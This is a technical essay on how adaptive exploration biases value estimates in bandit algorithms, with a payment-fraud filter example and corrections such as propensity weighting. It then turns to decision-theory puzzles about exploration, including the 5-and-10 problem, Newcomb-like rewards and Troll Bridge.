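The filter that blocks every order after one early fraud is an extreme case of the same asymmetry. How long the bias lasts depends on exploration. Nie and colleagues simulated a choice between two actions whose rewards had means of 1 and 0.75 and a standard deviation of 1. A purely greedy agent had a bias of about −0.2 after 1,000 rounds. An epsilon-greedy agent that explored a tenth of the time had a bias of −0.25 after 16 rounds, but they report that its bias practically disappears in long runs, because it keeps returning to the actions it has underrated.

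They also tested a direct correction, which fits the true means by maximum likelihood given the agent's sequence of choices. In short runs it left 2 to 18 per cent of the original bias. It requires exact knowledge of the selection rule and extra random noise in the agent's choices, so it cannot be used on the logs of an ordinary greedy system.

### When the averages come out too high

The theorem applies when the analyst chooses both the action and the date in advance. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, show that the sign of the bias can reverse when the data determine either one.

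Suppose an experimenter alternates between two actions and stops at the first success of action 1. If that success comes on the nth try of action 1, its observed success rate is 1/n. With a true rate of 0.5, the average of 1/n is 0.69, so the estimate is biased by +0.19 even though the order of the tries was fixed in advance. Selecting the action with the highest observed value also biases its estimate upward. If ten actions all have a true value of zero and the analyst observes each once, with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the ten observations averages about 1.5.

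So a company that ends its trial on the day the released orders first look profitable will tend to overestimate their value, as will one that tests ten kinds of order and reports the best. When adaptive sampling, stopping and choosing occur together, the net bias can go in either direction. Shin and colleagues prove that when lil' UCB, a well-known algorithm for finding the best action, reports its final choice, the average for that action is always too high. They call the earlier paper's title misleading because practitioners might take it to mean that observed averages are conservative.

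They also give an exact expression for the bias of a named action, whatever the rule for sampling and stopping:

bias = −Cov(average, N) / E[N]

Here N is the number of tries, and the covariance is positive when actions with good results are tried more often. In the three-round example, the covariance is 0.109 and the expected number of tries is 1.75, which gives −0.0625 again.

The agent can avoid this bias by averaging only the forced tries, provided it makes a random draw at every decision with a probability fixed in advance. The number of forced tries then does not depend on their results. The drawback is that the agent discards everything it learned about the action during periods when the action was greedy.

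### Weighting outcomes by propensity

Propensities make it possible to use all the data. Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, explain the method with a two-stage experiment that runs for a million rounds. Both of its actions have outcomes with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The experimenter picks between them at even odds in the first half, and in the second half has a 90 per cent chance of picking whichever action is ahead.

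Across a million simulated repetitions, the plain average for an action was too low. An action that is behind halfway through gets only 30 per cent of all tries, so its early bad luck keeps much more weight in its average than the early good luck of an action that is ahead, which gets 70 per cent. A short calculation gives a bias of about −0.27/√T for T rounds, or −0.00027 after a million rounds. This is tiny, but it is 18 per cent of the estimate's standard deviation, and a longer experiment does not reduce that share because both shrink at the same rate.

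*Inverse propensity weighting* counts each observed outcome as one divided by its propensity. If eₜ is the propensity of the action at decision t and Yₜ the outcome, the estimate is

(1/T) × Σ (Yₜ/eₜ if the agent took the action at t, and 0 otherwise)

Each term equals Yₜ/eₜ with probability eₜ and zero otherwise, so its expected value is the action's true mean. For example, if the filter releases orders with propensity 0.01, a released honest order counts as $300, a released fraudulent one counts as −$10,000, and the roughly 99 blocked orders for every release each count as zero.

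The weighting removes the bias but can increase the variance. In the two-stage experiment, an outcome in the second half gets a weight of 1.1 if the action is ahead and 10 if it is behind, so the second half contributes nine times as much variance when the action is behind. Across many repetitions, the estimates follow a mixture of a narrow distribution and a wide one. This mixture has heavier tails than a normal distribution, so very large errors happen more often than an interval based on the normal distribution allows for. In short epsilon-greedy runs of 8 to 40 rounds, Nie and colleagues found that the mean squared error of the weighted estimate was 2.4 to 4 times that of the plain average.

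*Augmented inverse propensity weighting* reduces the scatter by starting from a guess. Let m be an estimate of the action's value from earlier data. The score for decision t is

m + (Yₜ − m)/eₜ if the agent took the action, and m otherwise

With m = $2 and a propensity of 0.01, a blocked order scores $2, an honest released order scores $102, and a fraudulent released order scores −$10,198. The weight now applies only to the difference between the outcome and the guess. The average score is right however bad the guess is, because the corrections from released orders exactly cancel the guess's error on average. A good guess makes the corrections smaller, but it can't remove the randomness in the outcomes. Even if m is exactly right, the score has a variance of σ²/eₜ, where σ² is the variance of a single outcome.

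### What 0.5/t delivers after a million decisions

This variance formula shows how accurate the estimate is under a decaying schedule. Suppose the action stays non-greedy throughout, so that its propensity is 0.5/t, and take σ² = 1 and a correct guess m. The score for decision t then has a variance of 2t, and the variance of the average of all T scores is

(2 + 4 + 6 + … + 2T) / T² = T(T + 1)/T² = 1 + 1/T

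The variance of the estimate settles near 1. After a million decisions, the agent has tried the action about seven times, but its estimate is no more precise than a single observation.

The reason is that late tries get very large weights. If the filter releases an order at decision 800,000 and uses the plain weighted estimate, it multiplies the outcome by 1.6 million and divides by a million. That one order raises the estimate by $4.80 if it is honest and lowers it by $160 if it is fraudulent. Yet there is a 71 per cent chance that the filter releases no orders in the second half-million decisions.

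Hadad and colleagues therefore give the scores unequal weights hₜ, which brings the variance to approximately

σ² × Σ(hₜ²/eₜ) / (Σhₜ)²

The variance is smallest when each weight is proportional to the propensity, which gives little weight to scores from periods with little exploration. It then equals σ² divided by the sum of the propensities, which is the expected number of tries. For the 0.5/t schedule, the variance is 1/7.2, or 0.139, and the standard error is 0.37.

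So even with the best weighting, the estimate is only as accurate as one from about seven ordinary observations. For the payment filter, a single outcome has a standard deviation of about $10.25 at a fraud rate of 1 per cent, which gives a standard error of $3.80. That is almost twice the true value of $1.97, so the estimate cannot show whether these orders earn or lose money.

Running the filter for longer barely improves the estimate. To halve the standard error, the filter needs four times as many tries, or 28.8, which requires about 6 × 10²⁴ decisions with a logarithmic schedule. At a million decisions a second, that would take about 180 billion years.

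For schedules of the form 0.5/tᵃ with a below 1, the expected number of tries instead grows roughly as a power of T, 0.5 T^(1−a)/(1 − a), so halving the standard error multiplies the required number of decisions by 4^(1/(1−a)). The table again assumes outcomes with a variance of 1.

| Probability of trying the action at decision t | Expected tries in a million decisions | Standard error, equal weights | Standard error, weights proportional to propensity | Total decisions needed to halve the latter |
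|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5/t | 7.2 | 1.0 | 0.37 | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| 0.5/t^0.7 | 104 | 0.14 | 0.10 | about 100 million |
| 0.5/t^0.5 | 1,000 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 16 million |
| 0.5/t^(1/3) | 7,500 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 8 million |
| 0.001 throughout | 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 4 million |

The choice of weights matters most when exploration decays fastest. After a million decisions, the 0.5/√t schedule and the constant rate of 0.001 give the same accuracy, but the 0.5/√t schedule makes half its tries in the first 250,000 decisions, so its evidence is older.

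### Intervals that cover the truth

A correct standard error gives a valid interval only if the errors follow a roughly normal distribution. Hadad and colleagues prove that, with suitable weights, the errors become normal in the limit even when the propensities depend on past results. Their method for constructing such weights requires the propensity to stay above C/tᵃ for some positive constant C and some a below 1, a condition the 0.5/t schedule just misses. If the agent fixes its propensities in advance, the estimate weighted by propensity still converges under that schedule, but at the speed calculated above.

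Another simple choice is to make the weights proportional to the square root of the propensity, which keeps the estimate's spread from depending on chance. When the propensity is 0.5/t, the variance settles near one half, so it doesn't shrink toward zero either.

Hadad and colleagues tested their intervals in simulations with three actions and up to 100,000 rounds, where each action's propensity never fell below t^(−0.7)/3. When the actions differed clearly, the worst one was tried only about 50 times. The weighted intervals still had roughly correct coverage, so the normal approximation does not always need huge samples. But the noise in the outcomes was symmetric and bounded. If an order earns $3 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses $100 to fraud in the other, the approximation needs far more than 50 tries, because 50 orders contain only 0.5 frauds on average.

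The usual intervals around the plain average contained the true value far too rarely when the actions were equal or nearly equal. Hadad and colleagues also tried *confidence sequences*, which are intervals built to hold at every moment of the experiment at once. These let the analyst stop at any time and require no propensities, but they were often wide.

Other research studies which algorithms make the ordinary intervals valid without reweighting. The key property is *stability*, which Lai and Wei introduced in 1982. An algorithm is stable if the number of times it takes each action grows without limit, and the ratio of that number to a figure that depends on the problem and not on chance approaches one. The averages then behave in the limit as if an experimenter had fixed the sample sizes beforehand.

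Thompson sampling, one of the most popular algorithms, can lack this property. At each step it draws a plausible value for every action from its current beliefs and takes the action with the highest draw. *Stable Thompson Sampling* (Halder, Pan and Khamaru, 2025) reports 10,000 runs of the algorithm on two equally good actions. Across runs, the share of tries that went to the first action was spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, and the usual confidence intervals contained the true value too rarely.

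Their remedy is to widen the beliefs from which the algorithm draws by multiplying their variance by a slowly growing factor. Two equally good actions then each get close to half the tries, and coverage in their simulations matched the stated level. They describe the resulting increase in regret as modest and logarithmic. But the factor is less modest at realistic lengths: it was about 9.7 in their simulation of 10,000 rounds, and their upper bound on regret grows by the same factor. The modified algorithm takes inferior actions more often, which adds regret but also makes its estimates of those actions more accurate. Their proof allows at most two actions to tie for best, and *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026) addresses the harder case of more than two.

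UCB algorithms also differ in stability. Praharaj and Khamaru (2025), in *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms*, note that the standard version, UCB-1, is stable but that its guaranteed worst-case regret exceeds the best possible by a factor of √(log T). They prove that nine versions designed to remove that factor are unstable, and confirm in simulations that the averages do not follow a normal distribution. They leave open whether any algorithm can be stable and also achieve the best worst-case regret.

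Without stability, valid intervals have to be wider. *Avoiding the Price of Adaptivity* (2025) considers rewards that depend linearly on d features of the situation. If the analyst assumes nothing about how the agent chose its actions, the intervals must widen by a factor of order √(d log T) to allow for the worst case, where T is the number of decisions. A stable algorithm avoids this widening. With ten features and a million decisions, √(d log T) is about 12.

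A valid interval can still be too wide to be useful. Suppose the outcomes have unit variance and one action is better than another by a gap Δ. Ordinary Thompson sampling takes the inferior action about 2 ln T/Δ² times in T decisions, so the standard error of that action's average outcome is about Δ/√(2 ln T). After a million decisions, this is 0.19Δ. The gap is then about five standard errors, which is enough to show that the action is worse but gives only a rough measure of how much worse. Halving the error would take about 10²⁴ decisions, because ln T has to quadruple. Every algorithm that takes an inferior action a number of times proportional to log T has the same limit.

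### The price of accuracy in regret

To estimate the value of an inferior action more accurately, an agent has to take it more often, and the cost rises quickly. If 5 per cent of the orders from new shops are fraudulent, each release loses $2.15 on average, and its outcome has a standard deviation of about $22. To bring the standard error down to $1, the company has to release about 500 orders, at an expected loss of about $1,100. Halving the standard error to 50 cents quadruples both the number of orders and the expected loss.

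In *Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design* (2025), Simchi-Levi and Wang study the trade-off between regret and the accuracy of the estimated differences between actions, for bandits in general. They call an experiment *Pareto optimal* if no other design can improve one without worsening the other. They derive a condition that identifies such designs and construct one that can be adjusted to favour either goal.

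Xie, Cao and Xu (2026), in *Adaptive Combinatorial Experimental Design*, extend the idea to agents that choose sets of actions, such as a video platform combining several changes to its service. At decision t, their agent picks a set uniformly at random with probability 1/(2tᵃ), where the designer chooses a between 0 and ½. The guaranteed error after n decisions falls as n^(−(1−a)/2). At a = 0, half of all decisions are random and the error falls as 1/√n. At a = ½, a million decisions include about 1,000 random ones, and the error falls as n^(−1/4).

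A schedule of 0.5/t would correspond to a = 1, well beyond their range. Stopping at ½ makes sense because faster decay would lose accuracy without improving the worst-case order of the regret. Even an agent designed only to maximize reward has worst-case regret of order √n, since some actions are very hard to tell apart, and exploration at a = ½ adds regret of the same order. On an easy problem, where the best action is obvious, faster decay does reduce regret.

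Xie and colleagues also find that the platform's estimates become more accurate, with regret of the same order, when it sees the result of each change separately and not just the total.

*Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling* (Lin, Ham and Bojinov, 2026) first considers an experimenter who wants only accurate estimates. The best plan is then to try each action in proportion to the standard deviation of its outcomes. If the standard deviations are 1 and 3, the total squared error after N tries is 16/N, compared with 20/N for an even split. The experimenter has to estimate the standard deviations from early data, but the paper shows that this still beats an even split at modest sample sizes when the standard deviations differ enough. In the payment example, blocking always earns zero, so its standard deviation is zero and this plan would allow every order.

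They then combine estimation error and regret in a single objective and propose three policies whose combined loss shrinks as N^(−1/3), the best rate available even to a designer who knows the true means and variances and fixes the number of tries in advance. A simplified calculation gives the same rate. Suppose n of N decisions go to an inferior action with gap Δ and outcomes of unit variance. The standard error is 1/√n, and the average regret per decision is Δn/N. Their sum is smallest when

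n = (N/2Δ)^(2/3)

For a million decisions and Δ = 1, this gives 6,300 tries. The number of tries grows at this rate under a schedule that decays as 1/t^(1/3), which Rawson and Balan's analysis supports. A company that cares equally about the standard error and the average regret would therefore explore hundreds of times more than it would under a 0.5/t schedule.

All these calculations assume that the value of the action stays the same. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *The Price of Current-Effect Inference in Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, drop that assumption. They require an agent to state, at every decision, an interval for how much better or worse each action is *now* than a reference action. With high probability all the intervals must be correct, and after an initial period none may be wider than w. For K actions with rewards between 0 and 1, the extra regret this requires is, up to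 logarithmic factors,

(K/w²) × (1 + (L/w)^(1/β))

The constants L and β limit how fast the mean rewards can drift. With β = 1, L is the most that any mean can change over the whole run. The factor 1/w² is the usual scaling for the number of samples needed to estimate a mean to within w. The bracketed term is roughly the number of times the agent has to collect fresh data because the old data have become unreliable. The agent needs this much exploration even if the same action is best throughout, in which case exploring would not increase its reward.

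Their algorithm, TRACE, divides the run into blocks, tries every action a fixed number of times at the start of each block, and spends the rest of the block maximising reward. With two actions, a million decisions, intervals no wider than 0.2 and a 5 per cent chance of any error, TRACE reserves about 37,000 decisions for estimation if the mean rewards cannot drift, and about 183,000 (18 per cent) if each mean can drift by up to 0.1 over the run. These decisions are split equally between the two actions. The figures are high partly because all the intervals have to hold at once. A second version of the algorithm stops sampling an action early when forecasts of its rewards prove accurate.

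The agent also has to know L and β in advance. Sahu and Wells prove that an agent with low regret cannot in general learn from its own data how fast the world is changing. Even if the rewards never change, the agent may collect too few recent samples of the inferior actions to rule out a change in their rewards, and intervals that allow for such a change have to be wider.

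## When a random try and a deliberate choice have different consequences

An agent can know exactly what happens when it tries an action at random and still be wrong about what would happen if it adopted that action. The payment filter can make this mistake, because fraudsters may ignore a few random releases but exploit a filter that lets every order from a new shop through. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, give an example from traffic. Each day a self-driving car picks at random between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which it has picked, so they treat the car the same either way, and careful driving probably comes out ahead. But if every such car drives carefully, other drivers learn that these cars give way, and start cutting them off. Journeys then take much longer than in the trial, and some of the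 safety benefit disappears.

More random tries don't correct this error, because they measure the same wrong quantity more precisely. Decision theorists study a stripped-down version of this problem, in which the reward depends on a prediction of what the agent will do. Their work grew out of a simpler problem that random tries do solve.

### The 5-and-10 problem

The simpler problem is that an agent can be uncertain about its own behaviour. A program's code determines its output, but someone who hasn't had time to run it may still be unsure what the output will be. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this uncertainty, because it requires certainty about everything that follows logically from what one knows. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) handle it with a betting market. Each mathematical statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement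 is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price is the statement's probability. For example, a share in "this remote digit of π is a 7" should cost about 10 cents. The traders are programs that run reasonably fast, and a slow theorem prover gradually settles the bets. A *logical inductor* is any market in which no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues construct one but call it impractical, because it is inefficient and its good properties mostly appear only in the long run.

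An agent is also a program, so the market can price statements about what the agent will do and what it will earn. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) considers an agent that repeatedly chooses between a $5 note and a $10 note and wants only money. In each round, it looks up the market's expected reward conditional on taking each note. It takes the $5 note if the expected reward for doing so is higher, and the $10 note otherwise.

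This agent can end up taking the $5 forever. The expected rewards come from conditional bets. A buyer might pay 1 cent for a contract that pays out the agent's reward if the agent takes the $10. If the agent takes the $5 instead, the contract is void and the buyer gets the cent back. Now let one trader start with most of the money in the market:

1. The trader offers contracts on the $10 note at 1 cent, in such numbers that nobody else can afford to push the price up. It keeps the price of contracts on the $5 note at $5.
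2. The agent compares 1 cent with $5 and takes the $5.
3. The contracts on the $5 note pay exactly what they cost. The contracts on the $10 note are void.
4. The trader has lost nothing, and does the same in the next round.

The trader would lose $9.99 on each contract it sold for a cent if the agent ever took the $10, but the low price ensures that the agent never does. Other traders may know the true value, but they can't profit from knowing it, so the market still counts as a logical inductor. The trader's account is false for the $10 note but exactly right for the action the agent takes, so it resembles the decoys that trap greedy bandit algorithms.

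In a comment on Garrabrant's post, Sam Eisenstat points out that this case is easy to solve. The agent can prove that taking the $10 yields $10, so a market that gives probability 1 to everything already proved would price the contract correctly. The example stands in for problems where the agent can't prove what its actions lead to and has to generalise from experience.

Agents that rely entirely on proofs have a similar problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes one that takes the $5 if it can prove that doing so is better. Suppose it proves the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". It then takes the $5, which makes the statement true, because in formal logic an if-statement with a false condition counts as true. The agent can therefore prove that a proof of the statement would make it true. By *Löb's theorem*, if an agent can prove this about a statement,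 it can also prove the statement itself. So with enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Giving the agent some doubt about what it will do makes the conditional estimates well defined, but they can still be wrong. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an agent that will take the best action only if cosmic rays damage its circuits. Conditional on taking that action, the agent is damaged and would pay a large sum to have itself reset, so the best action looks bad.

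Forced exploration works better because the agent actually takes the action. Garrabrant's modified agent first checks whether the market gives either action a probability below some small ε, and if so takes that action. The contracts on the $10 note then sometimes come due, and the rich trader loses $9.99 on each one. Eventually the trader can no longer hold the price down, and the agent takes the $10 in all but a fraction ε of rounds. *Embedded Agency* adds that the agent must not be able to foresee when it will explore. If it could, it might treat the exploratory rounds as a separate case and learn nothing from them about the others.

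### A reward that depends on the prediction

An agent that explores can take the same action by choice or by a random draw, and Garrabrant objects that the two can have different consequences. In his example, the agent receives the note it takes plus $100 times the market's probability that it will take the $5. (He divides all the amounts by 1,000, which doesn't affect the argument.) If the agent takes one note in 99 per cent of rounds and the other in 1 per cent, and the market has learned this, the rewards are as follows.

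| What the agent usually takes | Reward when it takes the $10 | Reward when it takes the $5 | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| The $10 | $11 | $6 | $10.95 |
| The $5 | $109 | $104 | $104.05 |

Whatever the agent's habit, taking the $10 pays $5 more than taking the $5. The market has no information about which rounds the agent will explore in, so an exploratory choice doesn't change its probability. The agent therefore learns to take the $10 and earns about $11 a round, although a habit of taking the $5 would earn about $104.

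The agent's estimate for the untaken action is $6, exactly what a random try pays, so the estimate is counterfactually calibrated for a random try. But it is $98 less than the agent would earn if it changed its policy and regularly took the $5.

This is a version of *Newcomb's problem*, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor put the million in the opaque box only if it expected you to take that box alone.

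The same thing can happen between agents. If an opponent in a prisoner's dilemma tries to match what it predicts the agent will do, it won't predict the agent's random defections, so they earn a high reward. The agent then learns to defect, and the opponent comes to expect this and defects too. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of a candidate for a security guard job whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. The interviewer may not foresee a single random theft, or may dismiss it as a one-off, so stealing can look profitable when the candidate tries it at random. But the interviewer won't hire a candidate who steals as a matter of policy.

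A predictor that could foresee even the exploratory rounds would remove the difficulty. Randomly taking the $5 would then pay $105, while randomly taking the $10 would pay only $10, so the agent would learn from ordinary exploration to take the $5.

### What ordinary learners converge to

The problem also affects learners that use neither markets nor proofs. Bell and colleagues study methods such as Q-learning and SARSA in environments where rewards can depend on the agent's policy as well as its action. In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that takes one box with probability p expects

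one box: 10p

both boxes: 5 + 10p

policy as a whole: p × 10p + (1 − p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p

Taking both boxes always yields 5 more than taking one, but the policy as a whole does best at p = 1, where it earns 10 a round instead of 5.

Bell and colleagues call a policy *ratifiable* if every action it takes is optimal given that the agent follows that policy. Taking one box is not ratifiable, because an agent known to do so would gain 5 by taking both. They prove that if a learner becomes greedy in the limit and its action values become accurate, its policy can converge only to a ratifiable one. They also show that the common learning rules produce accurate action values when the agent explores infinitely often, its step sizes are suitable, and rewards vary continuously with the policy. A learner that meets the GLIE conditions can therefore settle only on taking both boxes.

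Without infinite exploration, a learner can settle on any policy that always takes the same action, including one-boxing. A purely greedy agent that starts by taking one box and gets a good enough result to repeat the choice will keep earning 10. If it explored, it would learn that taking both boxes in a random trial yields 15, so it couldn't settle on one box.

A learner's policy may also never converge. For example, an agent that averages all its past rewards and has a long record of one-boxing switches when a random try of both boxes pays 15. Taking both then pays only 5, so after a few rounds its average for that action falls below 10 and the agent switches back, until the next random tries restart the cycle. If exploration is rare, the agent still takes one box most of the time.

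Bell and colleagues prove that every environment of this continuous kind has a ratifiable policy, but that some learners can't reach one. In Death in Damascus, Death goes to whichever of two cities he predicts you will choose, and the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with equal probability. An epsilon-greedy agent with decaying exploration always favours one city, so it can't converge. In a variant where one city is less dangerous, Boltzmann exploration reliably found the best policy as long as it became greedy slowly enough. But in simulations of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that uses the agent's own probabilities, where the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning, the agents kept oscillating between actions, and the swings grew longer.

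They suggest that learners could instead estimate the value of a whole policy. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) applies this idea to small bandit and Newcomb-type problems, with an agent that plans for whichever of the possibilities it considers gives the lowest expected reward.

### Exploration of density zero

Researchers on logical inductors first tried to reduce the losses from exploration. With a fixed ε, the agent keeps taking worse actions in the same share of rounds forever. *Density Zero Exploration*, a 2017 post that sets out an idea of Garrabrant's, has the same two requirements as GLIE, that the agent explore infinitely often and that its exploration rate fall to zero. Infinite exploration is meant here to bankrupt malicious traders. If the agent explores with probability 2⁻ⁿ in round n, it explores only once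 in total on average, and a rich trader can afford the loss. If the probability is 1/n, a trader that makes a good action look bad in every round eventually runs out of money.

The trader might manipulate only rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, where the exploration probabilities 1/n have a finite sum. Cohen and colleagues found the same problem in 1/t schedules. The post's solution is to run many schedules at once, one for every set of rounds that a fast program can pick out. Each set X has a weight p(X), and the weights sum to 1. In the kth round in X, that set adds p(X)/k to the probability of exploring.

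The contributions within any one set sum to infinity, but the total probability in a round tends to zero. The schedule can still miss sparser sets of rounds, but no fast program can identify them, and every trader is a fast program.

The guarantee takes effect extremely slowly. If the powers of two have a weight of 0.01, their own schedule yields an average of only 0.07 exploratory rounds among the first thousand of them.

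A difficulty with delayed feedback came up in 2018. These agents use the market's probabilities instead of a coin toss to decide when to explore, so one has to prove that they explore as often as intended. The natural proof uses a trader that sells shares in the statement "the agent explores in this round". If the agent stopped exploring, the seller would collect about 1/k per share, never have to pay out, and make unlimited profits, which a logical inductor rules out.

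But the proof fails if it takes a very long time to find out whether a round was exploratory. A seller that carries on without waiting may build up unlimited debts, while one that waits for each result trades so rarely that its total income may be finite.

We can solve this by assuming a computable limit on the delay, which lets us choose a sparser set of rounds, each of which comes after the previous result is known. This set has its own schedule with an infinite sum, so the seller can wait for every result and still earn an unlimited amount if exploration stops. The agent must therefore explore infinitely often in the sparser set, and so in the original set too.

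Density-zero exploration reduces the loss from random tries, but it doesn't change what they measure. In Garrabrant's example, as exploration fades, taking the $5 at random pays $5, taking the $10 as usual pays $10, and the agent still misses the $100.

### Exploring predictably

If the trouble is that nobody can foresee the random tries, the agent could make them predictable. *Predictable Exploration*, also from 2017, considers using a simple, predictable source of pseudorandom numbers and finds two problems. First, if the agent's own market can predict the draw, it can predict the action, and the bets on the other actions are void again. Second, in a game, other players can exploit predictable actions. An agent that predictably cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma gives its opponent a reason to defect, so the agent would learn that cooperation isn't worthwhile.

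For games, the post proposes that the agent explore policies instead of single actions. Its example is NicerBot, which cooperates with a slightly higher probability than it expects from its opponent. If it expects the opponent to cooperate 60 per cent of the time, it might cooperate 65 per cent. An opponent that can see this policy does best by cooperating, so the agent learns that being NicerBot works well. But some simpler learners would defect anyway, and a shrewd opponent might defect until the agent offered an even more generous policy.

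To keep the conditional bets meaningful, the agent can choose its policy using an early state of the market, which has had less time to compute. The early market can't predict the exploratory draw, but a predictor that runs the market for longer can. Suppose that in Garrabrant's example the agent makes its draw at the early stage and the reward depends on the later market's prediction. Taking the $5 at random then pays about $105, and taking the $10 at random pays about $10, so the agent correctly learns that taking the $5 pays more. The policy can still use the later market's better estimates to pick the final action.

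The drawback is that the agent relies on a less informed market for its most important choice. The post doesn't settle how early the agent can make that choice and still choose sensibly.

### Troll Bridge

In the simple version of the Troll Bridge problem in *Musings on Exploration* (2018), an agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0.5 or cross a bridge for a reward of 1. A troll blows up the bridge, leaving the agent with 0, if and only if the agent is crossing because of an exploration step. The agent therefore always gets 0 when it crosses at random, even though it would get 1 by crossing deliberately.

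An ordinary learner's long-run behaviour depends on what it initially expects from crossing. If it expects little, it crosses only at random, always gets 0, and never crosses by choice. If it expects a lot, it crosses deliberately in 98 per cent of rounds and at random in 1 per cent. Its average reward from crossing is then 0.99, so it keeps crossing.

Agents that reason logically do worse. *Troll Bridge*, which sets out results by Eisenstat, shows that they refuse to cross whatever they believed at first. Let X be the statement "if I cross, the bridge blows up". If the agent had a proof of X, it would never cross by choice, so it could cross only by exploring, and the troll would blow up the bridge. A proof of X would therefore make X true. By Löb's theorem, X is provable, and an agent that accepts proofs will stop crossing once it finds this one. (The full argument also covers the possibility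 that the agent's logic is inconsistent, in which case the troll blows up the bridge too.)

An agent based on a logical inductor might cross safely for a long time, earning a reward of 10 each time, and then find the proof and stop. It would stop even if an explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001, because it would be certain of the explosion and would get zero by staying put.

Proof-based agents avoid the false proofs of the 5-and-10 problem with the *chicken rule*, under which an agent that proves it won't take an action immediately takes it. In Troll Bridge, the new proof depends on that rule, or on the exploration that plays the same role. Dropping the rule would bring back the false proofs, which are much more common.

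*Musings on Exploration* calls the problem unfair because one can design a similar troll for almost any algorithm that explores. A troll that punishes experiments keeps the agent from finding out what causes what, so it is unreasonable to expect the agent to do well. This is a good defence of the ordinary learner, which gets nothing every time it tries the bridge. It is less convincing for the logical agent, which has a long record of safe crossings and abandons it because of a circular argument.

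*Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) constructs a special logical inductor that appears to cross, but calls the solution "horribly hacky". *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) proposes that the agent keep its estimate of what an action would cause separate from its belief conditional on taking the action. The two should agree in real situations, but a proof that crossing is bad need not lower the causal estimate, so the agent could cross despite the proof, which breaks the circular reasoning. The post offers this as a research direction and does not work out a construction.

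### Testing hypotheses instead of actions

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, do without estimates for untaken actions. In each round, their agent chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get, between 0 and 1. It also has a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent has to meet two conditions:

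- *No overestimation*: in the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it receives.
- *Coverage*: if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must test it infinitely often by doing what it recommends. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

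The agent doesn't have to try every action infinitely often, because it never needs to test a hypothesis that recommends a bad option and accurately predicts a low reward for it.

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much lose their wealth. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance, for example 1/(n i²) in round n for the ith hypothesis. The allowance shrinks each round, but its sum over all rounds is infinite, so even a hypothesis that has lost its wealth can eventually bid again.

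With this allowance, the agent overestimates its rewards by at most 24 in total over the first million rounds. But if the tenth hypothesis promises 0.6 and has no other income, it can't bid the full 0.6 until about round 6 × 10²⁵. Testing a hypothesis infinitely often can be as slow here as under a 1/t exploration schedule.

The paper proves that if some option always pays at least a certain amount when the agent takes it, and a fast program can identify the option and the amount, then the agent's long-run average reward is at least that amount. The agent also learns to value unpredictable bets, such as bets on remote digits of π, at their average payoff. Two such agents can learn to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will.

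The first result implies that the agent learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem. A hypothesis that recommends one box and promises the large reward proves correct in every test, provided that the predictor also foresees the tests. In Garrabrant's example, the predictor may not foresee them, so taking the $5 guarantees only $5, while taking the $10 guarantees $10. The theorem therefore guarantees no more than $10 a round.

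Bandit theory usually judges an agent by its regret, which requires a value for the actions it didn't take. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example where this is a poor standard. One option gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. An agent that always takes the first option earns 0.5 a round, but its regret is also 0.5 a round, even though it could never have received the 1. Their agent learns to take the first option. They don't require random choices for the sake of low regret, because reducing regret can mean earning less.

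The agent can therefore behave well without counterfactual calibration, since it estimates only the reward of the option it picks. That doesn't help a company that wants to know what its blocked payments would have earned. The theory also covers only the reward in the current round, so it leaves out any effect of a test on later rounds.

### A device for beliefs or a source of evidence

In the comments on *An environment for studying counterfactuals* (2018), one reader calls exploration a hack. The reader argues that an agent that is still deliberating doesn't yet know what it will do, and that a good decision theory should work with that natural uncertainty without forcing the agent to make random choices. Another reader asks why, then, almost all bandit algorithms explore. The reply is that bandit problems have many rounds, so what the agent learns early is useful later, whereas exploring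 in a one-shot problem only avoids conditioning on an event with probability zero.

The 5-and-10 problem is of the second kind, since the agent could work out the value of each note without taking it. The payment filter is of the first kind, because reasoning alone cannot establish the fraud rate among orders from new shops.

A comment on *Musings on Exploration* suggests that the distinction is less sharp for logical inductors. A powerful agent can simulate simpler agents facing the same problem and learn from their random tries, so exploration can be informative even for an agent that chooses only once. The reply says that the standard design still makes each agent explore, no matter how much it has learned from the others.

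A small probability of exploring works poorly even as a way to make beliefs well defined. *Musings on Exploration* points out that a conditional estimate divides by the probability of the condition, which magnifies any error. If the agent takes an action with probability 0.01, an error of 0.001 before the division becomes an error of 0.1. Inverse propensity weighting magnifies noise for the same reason.

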